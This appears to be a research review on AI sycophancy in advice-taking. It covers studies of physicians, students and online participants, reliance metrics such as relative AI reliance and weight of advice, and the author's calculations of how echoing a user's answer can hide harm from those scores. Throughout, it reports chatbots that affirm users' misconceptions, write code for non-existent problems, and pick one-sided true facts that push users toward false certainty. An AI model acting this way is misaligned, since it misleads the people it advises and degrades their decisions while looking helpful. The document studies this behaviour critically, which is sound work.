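*Who Goes First?* (2022) offers some evidence from 19 veterinary radiologists, who read animal X-rays with an AI that flagged possible findings. After each image, they said whether they would want a colleague's opinion before the final diagnosis. The eleven who saw the AI's flags from the start wanted a colleague's opinion on 1% of the findings that both they and the AI had identified, and on 11% of those that only they had identified. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the flags, and their rates were 3% and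 6%.

The difference fits the worry, but it is smaller and less certain for the radiologists who judged first. Some participants never wanted a second opinion, and all of them were only saying what they would do, not actually consulting a colleague. No group read the X-rays without AI, so we can't tell whether agreement reduced the desire for a second opinion or disagreement increased it. The AI also wasn't sycophantic, so its agreement was more informative than simple repetition of the radiologist's view, and asking for fewer second opinions after it agreed may have been sensible.

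Failing to seek a second opinion doesn't always make a decision worse. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that people who saw a second opinion from another person alongside an AI's recommendation relied less on the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right. An accountant would probably correct the designer, but a friend who knows no more about tax than she does might talk her out of a right answer.

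Browsing records give some indication of how often people consult a second source. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *The New Shape of Search*, studied browser activity in the United States and Great Britain in February 2026. In about half of the sessions that included an AI assistant, the user opened no other web page once the chat had begun. This includes 34.1% of sessions in which they visited no other page at all and 18.3% in which they visited other pages only before the chat. The records leave out phone apps and conversations with other people. They also don't show whether the assistant agreed with the user, so they can't show that agreement ended the search.

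Over time, an AI that agrees with its users might make asking other people less appealing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that talking to other people came to seem harder and less rewarding with use of a sycophantic assistant than with use of a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. A person who stops consulting friends for this reason would lose their advice even on questions they never put to an AI.

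### Being pushed further in the wrong direction

In the model, an answer is either right or wrong, but many wrong decisions can get worse. Someone inclined to put a third of their savings into one company's shares might put in half after an assistant praises the idea. The praise could do harm even if they would never have reconsidered alone.

There is little evidence so far that chatbot advice pushes people further toward their first leanings than they would go without it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared people who used a chatbot with people who did not. They did not detect such a push, even with a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic.

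Naveed and Fain had 200 people talk to one of four versions of an assistant about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between the versions, but people who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence than people who talked to the ordinary one. A sycophantic assistant may therefore fail to raise doubts rather than make people more certain, but the experiment had no group without AI, so it can't confirm this. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more convinced they were in the right after sycophantic replies, but their study also lacked a no-AI group.

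### What echoing does for people who start right

How much an echo's protection against the AI's own mistakes is worth depends on how many users start right. Keeping the other values the same, the model gives these shares of right final answers:

| Users who start right | No AI | AI never echoes | AI always echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37% | 61% | 31% |
| 60% | 64% | 75% | 61% |
| 90% | 91% | 89% | 90% |

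When most users start wrong, those with an echoing assistant miss a large benefit from independent advice. When 90% start right, the independent assistant misleads more people than it corrects, so users do slightly better with an assistant that always echoes. With these values, echoing overtakes independent advice once about 87% of users start right. If the AI's own answers were right 95% of the time, this threshold would be about 96%. In every row, people without AI do a little better than people with an echoing assistant because they check more.

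The protection matters most for people who are easily persuaded. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants with no prior knowledge of AI readily gave up a correct first choice for a misleading suggestion, while those with experience of AI were more sceptical. Participants who had spent longer on their own decision were also less likely to change it.

An assistant's tone can affect how readily people accept its advice, even when the advice doesn't repeat their own view. In *AI Sycophancy*, LaMontagne reports that Raphaël Raux, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that some people respond better to advice given kindly. If so, a flattering assistant that still gave the designer the right total might be more likely to persuade her. But Yazan and colleagues found that when a chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it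 was warm than if it was neutral, so a friendly manner can also make bad advice more persuasive.

The share of users who start right must also be measured among those who ask for advice. If the designer consults the assistant only about sums she finds confusing, she may start right on 90% of her sums overall but on far fewer of those she asks about. Echoing would then protect her much less often than if she asked about all her sums.

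## How is good reliance measured when the person judges first?

The model above depends on f and g, the rates at which users accept advice that would correct them and advice that would mislead them. Researchers estimate both with what psychologists call a judge-advisor system, in which a person gives an answer, receives advice, and then gives a final answer. The usual scores measure how people respond when the advice contradicts them. They don't measure s, the share of cases in which the assistant echoes the user, so a sycophantic assistant can make decisions worse without changing the scores.

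### Why the first answer matters

Some studies record only the final answer and count how often people follow right and wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this count doesn't distinguish people the AI misled from people who would have made the same mistake alone.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked skin specialists whether the lesions in a set of images were melanomas or nevi (ordinary moles). The specialists first diagnosed the images alone. At least two weeks later they saw the same images with an AI's diagnosis, and at least two weeks after that, with the AI's diagnosis and an explanation of the features behind it. In this last phase, they agreed with the AI in 67.9% of the cases where it was wrong.

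In *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) compared 109 physicians' first diagnoses with their diagnoses from the last phase, across 1,508 decisions.

| | Physician kept the first diagnosis | Physician changed it |
|---|---|---|
| True confirmation (both right) | 795, right at the end | 58, wrong at the end |
| True conflict (physician wrong, AI right) | 160, wrong at the end | 199, right at the end |
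| False conflict (physician right, AI wrong) | 82, right at the end | 64, wrong at the end |
| False confirmation (both wrong) | 131, wrong at the end | 19, right at the end |

With only two possible diagnoses, every change either corrects an error or introduces one. The physicians' initial diagnoses were right in 66.2% of cases, and their final diagnoses were right in 72.6%.

The AI was wrong 296 times, and the physicians' final diagnosis matched its mistake in 195 of those cases. In 131 of the 195, they had already made the same mistake before seeing any advice. In the other 64, they had given up a correct diagnosis. A study that recorded only final answers could have counted all 195 as excessive trust in the AI. The AI received only the image, so all the false confirmations in these data are coincidental, not sycophantic.

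Asking for a first answer may also change how much people rely on the advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. The three-step procedure fits the designer's case, because she had her figure of 18,000 before she opened the chat, but it probably understates how much people follow an assistant when they ask before thinking the question through.

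### The common measures

Five measures apply to questions with a right answer. The last column gives their values for the dermatology data, calculated from the counts above.

| Measure | Formula | Dermatology data |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 1,189 / 1,508 = 79% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the advice ÷ initial disagreements | 263 / 505 = 52% |
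| Relative AI reliance | Wrong starts corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong starts with right advice | 199 / 359 = 55% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right starts kept against wrong advice ÷ all right starts with wrong advice | 82 / 146 = 56% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Right final answers after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 281 / 505 = 56% |

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of ratios, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Other researchers have adopted them, for example in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024). Relative AI reliance estimates f directly. On a question with two possible answers, g is one minus relative self-reliance. The dermatology data give 0.55 and 0.44, as in the worked example.

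For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance from the initial estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the designer starts at 18,000, hears 11,000 and settles on 14,500, the weight is (−3,500)/(−7,000), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

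The two reliance ratios are informative only as a pair. Someone who accepts 30% of all advice at random will correct 30% of their wrong first answers when the advice is right and keep 70% of their right ones when it is wrong. Their relative self-reliance of 70% comes only from rarely taking advice, not from skill at recognising bad advice. With two possible answers, the ratios of a person who can't tell good advice from bad add up to 100%. A sum above 100% is evidence of some ability to tell them apart.

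Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the reviews they saw. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. This means that people accepted right advice 29.6% of the time and wrong advice 28.1% of the time, which a general reluctance to follow the AI would explain. The researchers, however, took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9% and relative self-reliance stayed about the same, at 69.5%. The highlighting may therefore have helped people judge the advice a little, although the rise in relative AI reliance was only just significant (p = 0.05).

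An intervention can also improve one ratio while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that described only features of the case. The explanations with examples also lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. People seem to have followed the AI more often, including when it was wrong.

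A single combined score can hide a failure to override wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they did not help people override wrong advice. People overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

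### Comparing people with an ideal user

If an AI is right in 90% of similar cases and the person in 60%, following the AI is sensible, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Relative self-reliance still counts the choice as a failure whenever the AI turns out to be wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance treats such choices like serious misjudgments. They propose comparing people with an ideal user who has the same information.

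The ideal user sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better one. The framework uses four scores:

- R is the ideal user's average score.
- R∅ is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better overall.
- Rm is the score of an ideal user who must accept the AI's advice exactly as often as the real person does when the two disagree.
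- B is the real person's score.

The difference R − R∅, written Δ, is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues then divide the person's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rm) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / Δ

The reliance loss comes from accepting advice too often or too seldom, and the discrimination loss comes from accepting it in the wrong cases.

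The dermatology counts can illustrate this if we assume the ideal user could always tell who was right when the physician and the AI disagreed. No real user could do that from an image, so the example overstates what was possible. The ideal user would get 1,358 diagnoses right, all except the 150 where both were wrong. Always following the AI would give 1,212, so Δ is 146 diagnoses. The physicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 263 disagreements. An ideal user limited to 263 acceptances would accept only correct advice and get 1,262 diagnoses right, while the physicians got 1,095. The reliance loss is therefore 96/146, or 0.66, and the discrimination loss is 167/146, or 1.14. On these assumptions, physicians should have accepted the AI's advice more often, but choosing better when to accept it would have helped them more.

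Schemmer and colleagues set a similar standard for the group as a whole. They say people have achieved appropriate reliance when they do better with the AI than either would do alone. The dermatologists did not meet this standard, because their 72.6% was below the AI's 80.4%.

### What happens to the scores when the AI echoes the user

Except for the agreement fraction, the measures above either leave out cases of agreement or, in the framework of Guo and colleagues, take the advice as given. Schemmer and colleagues exclude agreement on purpose, because if a person gives the same answer before and after an AI agrees with them, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If the person changes to an answer that neither had proposed, Schemmer and colleagues count this as collaboration, not reliance. Guo and colleagues also define the reliance level only for disagreements.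 This is reasonable for a classifier that never receives the user's answer, because the user can't influence how many disagreements there are.

A chatbot that knows the user's answer can repeat it instead of disagreeing, which removes the case from the score. Suppose the AI had learned each physician's first diagnosis and repeated it in a random half of the cases where they would have disagreed. The calculation below is the author's own, not a result from either paper. It assumes that physicians would have changed their diagnoses as rarely when the AI repeated them as they did when it really agreed.

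| | As measured | Half of disagreements echoed | All disagreements echoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 55% | 55% | undefined |
| Relative self-reliance | 56% | 56% | undefined |
| Switch fraction | 52% | 52% | undefined |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 56% | 56% | undefined |
| Agreement fraction | 79% | 85% | 91% |
| False confirmations | 150 | about 330 | 509 |
| Right final diagnoses | 72.6% | about 69% | about 66% |

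If the AI echoes the physicians in half of the cases where it would have disagreed, about 180 true conflicts become false confirmations. The physicians respond to the remaining disagreements as before, so all four scores based on disagreements stay the same, even though about 50 fewer diagnoses are right. With full echoing, accuracy returns to the level the physicians reached alone, and the four scores cannot be calculated because no disagreements remain. The agreement fraction rises, which a reader could easily mistake for growing acceptance of a useful tool.

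If the echoing isn't random, the scores can even improve. Suppose the AI echoed the physician only in the 160 true conflicts in which the physician went on to reject its advice. Relative AI reliance would rise from 55% to 100%, because only the 199 accepted corrections would remain in the calculation, even though no more patients would be diagnosed correctly. A smaller increase could occur in practice if confident people state their views more firmly and the assistant echoes them more often. The remaining disagreements would then mostly involve less certain people, who are easier to correct.

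Comparing people with an ideal user doesn't solve the problem, because the ideal user receives the echoed advice too. If the AI echoes the physician in half of the cases where it would have disagreed, an ideal user could get at most 78% of diagnoses right, down from 90%. In the illustration above, the physicians' shortfall from the ideal shrinks from 263 diagnoses to about 133, so they appear to use the AI better. Δ also halves, from 146 to 73, so the combined loss stays at about 1.8. A researcher could see the damage only by calculating the ideal user's score from the advice the AI would have given without knowing the physician's view.

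The weight of advice has the same weakness. If the assistant repeats the designer's 18,000, the formula divides by zero, so researchers have to leave the case out. Partial agreement is harder to notice. If the assistant shifts its advice most of the way towards her figure, to 16,600, and she again moves halfway towards the advice, she settles on 17,300. Her weight of advice is still 0.5, but her error is 6,300 instead of 3,500.

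### Three errors or eight cases?

Wies and colleagues published their counts in reply to *False conflict and false confirmation errors are crucial components of AI accuracy* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler, 2024), a comment on the melanoma study. According to the reply, Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguished three errors: keeping a wrong diagnosis that the AI shares (false confirmation), giving up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one (false conflict), and rejecting the AI's correct diagnosis (true conflict).

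Wies and colleagues agreed that these errors matter and added a fourth, in which a physician abandons a correct diagnosis even though the AI agrees with it. They also argued that researchers should count the four kinds of case that end in a correct diagnosis, which gives the eight cells of the table above. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* has since applied the same eight cases to lung cancer.

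Calculating an error rate requires counting successes as well as errors. Rosenbacke and colleagues had claimed that, for the weakest physicians, the AI "helped stamp out true conflict errors", in which a physician rejects right advice. Wies and colleagues checked this against all the cases in which such an error could have occurred. They found that the 20 weakest physicians were slightly more likely to make this error than physicians overall, rejecting right advice in 52 of 104 true conflicts (50%), compared with 160 of 359 (44.6%) for all physicians.

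Which error looks most serious also depends on whether it is reported as a count or as a share of the cases where it could occur. True conflict errors, in which physicians rejected correct advice, were the most common, with 160 cases against 131 false confirmation errors, in which the AI agreed with a wrong diagnosis. But physicians corrected their diagnosis in more than half of true conflicts, while 87% of the diagnoses that began as false confirmations stayed wrong. Explanations helped only slightly with true conflicts, with physicians rejecting correct advice 170 times without an explanation and 160 times with one.

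The reply also describes the correctness of the AI and of the physicians as independent, since the physicians first diagnosed the images without advice. Neither influenced the other, but the AI was still wrong more often when the physician started wrong (150 of 509 cases, or 29%) than when the physician started right (146 of 999, or 15%). Some lesions were probably hard for both. A researcher who assumed statistical independence and multiplied the two error rates would have estimated about 100 false confirmations instead of 150, missing a third of them.

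This overlap affected the weakest physicians most. They and the AI were both wrong in 41 of their 272 decisions (15%), compared with 13 of 205 (6%) for the 15 best physicians. The reliance ratios don't reflect this difference. Relative AI reliance was 50% for the weakest physicians and 54% for the best, while relative self-reliance was 75% for the weakest and 54% for the best. Judged by these ratios alone, the weakest physicians might seem to have used the AI better, though the ratios rest on small numbers, with only 13 true conflicts among the best physicians.

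### Changes that the AI may not have caused

Unlike users in an ordinary chat, the physicians in the melanoma study gave their first and last diagnoses at least four weeks apart, and Chanda and colleagues did not tell them that they were seeing the same images again. A physician whose two diagnoses differed may have forgotten the first one. By the last phase, the physicians had also seen the AI's diagnosis of each image once before.

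People who look twice at a difficult image sometimes judge it differently the second time. This could explain many of the 58 cases in which a physician abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI shared, and many of the 19 in which a physician abandoned a wrong one that the AI shared. Wies and colleagues suggest unrealistic explanations as another possible cause of the 58 cases. In an earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, dermatologists kept 99% of the wrong diagnoses that the AI shared.

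The same noise must affect the cases where physicians and the AI disagreed. If 10% of physicians would have changed their diagnosis on a second reading without any advice, about 36 of the 199 corrections and 15 of the 64 losses would have occurred anyway. The true figure could well be higher, because physicians are probably less consistent on the images where they and the AI disagree. Chanda and colleagues repeated one image in each set of 15 to measure how much each participant's answers varied. Repeating the whole set without AI would have shown how many changes to expect by chance.

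Chance may also explain part of the finding that the best physicians lost accuracy. Wies and colleagues confirmed that this group made 26 wrong diagnoses at first and 38 with the AI. They counted physicians as the best if their accuracy exceeded the AI's 80.4%. If that means accuracy on the first reading, as seems likely from the counts, the group included some physicians who had been lucky with a small set of images and would probably have done worse on a second reading even without AI. Part of the weakest physicians' improvement, from 47% to 64% right, was probably also due to chance, because some of them had been unlucky on the first reading.

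A second reading without AI would also supply one of the model's missing values, r0, the chance that a user finds a mistake without AI. In the study, r1, the same chance after the AI has agreed with the mistake, was about 13% (19 changes out of 150 false confirmations). Without r0, the study can't show whether the AI's agreement made physicians less likely to correct themselves.

### What a study should report

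To show false confirmation, a study should publish at least all eight counts for each group of participants and the accuracy over all decisions. If a question has more than two possible answers, the study should also separate shared mistakes from cases where the person and the AI are wrong in different ways, and report changes from one wrong answer to another. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) collected first and final answers in an experiment with several AI advisers at once. The same counts would work there if the researchers also recorded how many advisers agreed with the person.

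For numerical estimates, researchers should report the weight of advice with the average error before and after the advice. They should calculate the average error over all cases, including those where the advice equalled the first estimate, and report how often the two were equal.

Finding the cause requires two more pieces of information. The first is how often people change their answers when they judge twice without AI, with the same interval between judgments. The second is the assistant's answer to the same question when it doesn't know the person's view. In the example where the assistant echoes the person in half of their disagreements, the eight counts would include about 330 false confirmations. The assistant's independent answers would show that 150 of them would have occurred anyway and that the other 180 or so were sycophantic.

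## What happens to problem solving when the assistant accepts a misconception?

The AI in the melanoma study had no access to the physicians' opinions. In three newer experiments, people told a chatbot their ideas about a problem and then worked on it with the chatbot's help. They debugged programs, searched for a hidden rule or ranked survival equipment. In the debugging and rule experiments, people did worse with an assistant that followed their ideas than with one that didn't. In the survival experiment, people's mistakes tended to reappear in the advice, but there was no candid assistant for comparison. None of the experiments had a no-AI control, so they can't show that a sycophantic assistant leaves people worse off than working alone.

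### Debugging with a chatbot that never objects

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates two short programs to repair. Each program trained a machine-learning model, one to predict who earns a high income and the other to predict which wines are high quality. The researchers had planted four conceptual errors in each. For example, low earners outnumbered high earners ten to one in the income program's data, and the code did not correct for this. The students knew the basics of machine learning and got about three of five screening questions right on average.

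For each program, the students first wrote down what they thought was wrong and rated their confidence in 12 statements about the task. They then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the model with a chatbot's help before rating the statements again. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a candid one for the other, with the order balanced across students. The researchers did not tell them that the chatbots differed.

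Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Before each reply, a separate language model with access to the solutions wrote a list of the student's likely beliefs and misconceptions and passed it to the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to affirm every belief, never correct the student, and write code for whatever the student proposed. The candid chatbot had no instructions about agreement, because the list was enough to make it correct students' mistakes.

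The researchers compared the two chatbots beforehand on 80 questions that contained a misconception. A judge model rated the candid chatbot's answer as more accurate in 68% of comparisons and the sycophantic chatbot's in 23%. On 80 open questions with no misconception, the chatbots did not differ significantly.

Bo and colleagues scored the final models on F1, which combines the share of high earners (or good wines) a model finds with the share of its "high" predictions that are right. They rescaled the score so that 0% is the program as the students received it and 100% is the fully repaired version. On this scale, students improved their models by an average of 49.3% with the candid chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 72 points for this difference, so the candid chatbot clearly helped more, but the size of its advantage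 is uncertain.

The average was 4.8%, but the standard deviation was 63 points. With an average so close to zero and a spread that wide, some students must have left their model well below its starting score. They could have noticed the drop, because the program displayed test scores whenever they ran it, but the instructions did not say which score mattered. One misconception on the researchers' list was that the goal was to raise overall accuracy, and the sycophantic chatbot would have affirmed that too.

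### Did the misconceptions get stronger?

On statements they had been wrong about, students moved significantly towards the truth after using the candid chatbot but not after using the sycophantic one. Neither chatbot significantly changed their confidence in beliefs that were already right, and the number of statements they judged correctly did not differ significantly between the two. The data suggest that the sycophantic chatbot left wrong beliefs roughly unchanged, so students missed the correction the candid one would have given them. There is less support for Bo and colleagues' stronger claim that sycophancy reinforces misconceptions.

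The damage to students' beliefs may also depend on their experience with chatbots. On the natural reading of the researchers' regression, the sycophantic chatbot lowered confidence in the right answers by about 22 points on a 200-point scale for less frequent users and about 4 points for frequent users. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because only nine of the 24 students used chatbots less than daily.

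The students trusted the sycophantic chatbot no more than the candid one. They put misconceptions into their questions about equally often with both, and they followed the advice about equally often, but the advice itself differed. Bo and colleagues divided each session into stretches of work and labelled a stretch as over-reliance if the student made a conceptually wrong change because the chatbot had recommended it. Over-reliance took up 47.4% of the work with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the candid one. Part of this gap follows from the design, since the candid chatbot seldom recommended a wrong change for students to follow.

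One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a problem that the wine program didn't have. The chatbot agreed that the problem existed and wrote code to address it, and the student spent several more messages trying to get the irrelevant code to run. Another student rejected the candid chatbot's correct warning that the income model was overfitting, meaning that it had learned quirks of its training data. The student thought overfitting was impossible with only six input features, and later rated the chatbot as less reliable because of the warning.

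In interviews, 7 of the 24 students described a difference between the chatbots related to agreement. Another 5 mentioned other differences, such as tone or formatting, and 12 had noticed none. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. But they rated the candid chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas and for how much their model had improved, so they had some sense that one session had gone better. Some attributed the difference to their own questions, including one who thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions.

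The benefit of switching from an ordinary assistant to a candid one is probably smaller than the experiment suggests. The candid chatbot had help from a model that had the solutions, and the researchers encouraged students to start with their own theories, which some would not normally have done. In the pilot sessions, the two chatbots behaved similarly when people simply asked what was wrong with the code.

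Bo and colleagues also tested whether the 4.8% improvement differed from zero and found no significant difference. Zero here represents the untouched program, so the test does not compare students who used the chatbot with students working alone for 15 minutes. Students without a chatbot might have fixed one of the errors or made the model worse. The 95% interval runs from about −22% to 31%, so the sycophantic chatbot may have helped somewhat or done real damage.

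### How true examples can mislead a careful reasoner

The sycophantic chatbot in the debugging experiment gave bad advice, but an assistant can also mislead people with correct examples if it chooses them to fit what the user already believes. Batista and Griffiths analyze this effect using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and let them test other sequences. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8-10-12, which fitted. The real rule was any three increasing numbers, so 8-10-12 fitted both rules and could not reveal their mistake.

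*Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right the first time they announced one, and 21 found it eventually. It also reports a later objection to his reading of the results, which is that testing examples that fit your guess can expose an error. If the guess is too broad, some of the examples that fit it will break the real rule. The strategy fails when the guess is too narrow, as it usually was in Wason's task.

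In Batista and Griffiths' version, the rule is that all three numbers must be even, and the AI supplies the examples. Suppose, in a simplified case made up for illustration, that the numbers only go up to 20 and that a player who has seen 2-4-6 thinks two rules are equally likely. The broad rule, which is the true one, allows any three even numbers, so 1,000 sequences fit it. The narrow rule requires consecutive even numbers in rising order, so only 8 sequences fit it.

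An honest assistant would pick at random from the 1,000 sequences that fit the true, broader rule. Of these, 992 break the narrow rule, so one example would almost certainly be enough for the player to drop it. Suppose instead that the player names the narrow rule and the assistant picks a sequence to match, such as 8-10-12. The player assumes the sequence was picked at random from all those that fit the true rule. It would have a 1 in 8 chance of being picked under the narrow rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the broader one, so it is 125 times as likely under the narrow rule. The player's confidence in the narrow rule therefore rises from 50% to 99.2%.

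The player has applied Bayes' rule correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion. The assistant would have offered a sequence that fit the player's guess whichever rule was true, so the example is not evidence about the real rule.

Players who name the broad rule get a random even sequence and nearly all become certain of the broad rule. If half the players name each rule, average confidence in the narrow rule is still exactly 50% after the example. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general. The player's new confidence in a rule h after seeing an example d is

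p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) p(h′)

where the sum runs over all the rules the player considers. If players name each rule as often as their confidence in it warrants, and the assistant draws its example from the named rule, then the chance of receiving example d is also Σ p(d | h′) p(h′). When we average over all possible examples, this sum cancels the denominator and leaves p(h), the confidence the player started with. With an honest assistant, by contrast, each new example favours the rule that best predicts real examples, and over many examples confidence settles on the truth.

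This result depends on people naming rules in proportion to their confidence. If everyone names their favourite instead, the group's average changes. In the earlier example, with two explanations at 60% and 40%, everyone would name the first, and average confidence in it would rise to 74%. Unbiased evidence would have raised it by the same amount if the first explanation were true, but here the rise would happen even if it were false.

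### Longer conversations and warned users

Puzzle sequences are artificial, but an assistant can select facts in the same way. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a user who reasons perfectly but assumes the chatbot is impartial. In each round, the user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. The researchers counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

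This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened in half of the conversations when every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent evidence. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, it happened significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not remove it. A calculation from the simulation's settings shows why. In each round the chatbot has two facts to choose from, and each has a 60% chance of favouring the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and so supports the false answer 40% of the time. If the user has just stated the false answer, a sycophantic chatbot can support it whenever at least one of the two facts does, which is 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). The user treats the chosen fact as ordinary evidence and, on average, moves further from the truth.

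Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how much to discount its replies. This user reached false certainty less often but was still vulnerable. The simulations involved no people, so they show what selected evidence can do to an ideal reasoner but don't measure how often it misleads real users.

### Finding the rule with five chatbots

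Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people recruited online, who looked for the even-number rule with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated what they thought the rule was, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, so the chatbot supplied only two more before the final answer. Each participant used one of five versions of the chatbot, assigned at random.

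| Version | How it chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of even-number sequences, whatever the person had guessed | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | To fit the real rule but break the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | No instruction about sequences, but told to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% | Shown only in a graph |
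| Confirming | To fit both the real rule and the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Unmodified | No special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The agreeable version's average change in confidence lay somewhere between those of the random and confirming versions.

About 6% of people using the unmodified chatbot found the rule, compared with about 30% of people who saw random sequences, a difference of 23.6 percentage points (95% interval 13.2 to 34.0). The chatbot users also became slightly more confident, even though most of them had the wrong rule. People in the random group became much less confident, which was reasonable after seeing their guesses fail.

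The evidence for the other differences in discovery rates is weaker. The confirming and disconfirming versions did not differ significantly. The unmodified chatbot did significantly worse than the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043), and the 95% interval for that difference includes zero. Batista and Griffiths conclude that the unmodified chatbot was equivalent to the confirming one, but under their test, rates up to 11.9 percentage points apart could count as equivalent, which is a loose standard when the rates are about 6% and 8%.

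The random version is the closest of these to a candid assistant, because its examples did not depend on the person's guess. It also did better than the version designed to disprove people's guesses. A sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but still fits "goes up in equal steps", so a person could probably adjust their guess and continue. A random sequence is more likely to rule out all such guesses at once.

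Praise does not seem to have been the main problem. People with the agreeable chatbot found the rule twice as often as people with the unmodified one, though the paper reports no direct test of that difference. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes an experiment on attitudes with a similar result. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on people's certainty, while validation mainly affected how much they enjoyed the conversation.

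The unmodified chatbot may have offered matching examples for reasons other than a learned preference for agreement. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it could have treated a stated guess as a request to verify it, or continued the conversation in a consistent way. Language models are also poor at this kind of puzzle. In one study that *Failing to Falsify* cites, models could test up to 30 sequences before guessing a rule, and the best model succeeded only 26% of the time.

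Dropout rates differed between groups, with 16.1% of the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. If everyone who left the random group had failed to find the rule, its discovery rate would fall to about 25%, still far above the unmodified chatbot's. The task was also abstract, and participants had little at stake.

The experiment cannot show whether the unmodified chatbot was worse than no AI, because everyone received their sequences from a chatbot. People's first guesses, made after seeing only 2-4-6, would give a rough baseline, but the paper reports only how many had the correct rule at the end. Wason's participants worked without AI, and 21% were right on their first announcement, but they were looking for a different rule and chose their own tests, so their result is not comparable with this experiment's.

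### Mistakes that return as advice

In both experiments so far, the researchers told at least one chatbot to agree. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, instead gave people plain GPT-4o and tracked their mistakes. Sixty adults, aged 50 on average and with little chatbot experience, each completed four survival tasks, in which they ranked items by importance. For each task, they made an initial ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o, and submitted a final one. The researchers did not give GPT-4o the experts' ranking.

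They scored each top-six ranking against the experts' ranking on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and the highest places count most. They scored GPT-4o's advice the same way, using another model to extract the recommended ranking from the conversation.

People who started with worse rankings received worse advice (b = 0.478, 95% interval 0.125 to 0.831). On this estimate, someone whose initial ranking scored 0.20 lower than another person's would receive advice that scored about 0.10 lower. On average, the initial rankings contained 2.2 items that did not belong in the experts' top six, and people whose rankings contained more of these items received advice that also contained more of them.

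Error carryover is the share of a user's mistakes that reappear in the assistant's advice. If someone wrongly includes three items and GPT-4o recommends two of them, carryover is 67%. Higher carryover was associated with modestly lower final accuracy (b = −0.092). People whose mistakes all reappeared in the advice finished about 0.09 lower than people for whom none did.

Carryover was associated with a much larger drop in the quality of the advice itself (b = −0.390), partly because of how mistakes were defined. A mistake is an item outside the experts' top six, so advice that repeats one has one fewer place for a correct item. Once carryover was taken into account, greater total overlap with the person's own ranking, including mistakes, was associated with better advice, because the rest of the overlap consisted of correct items.

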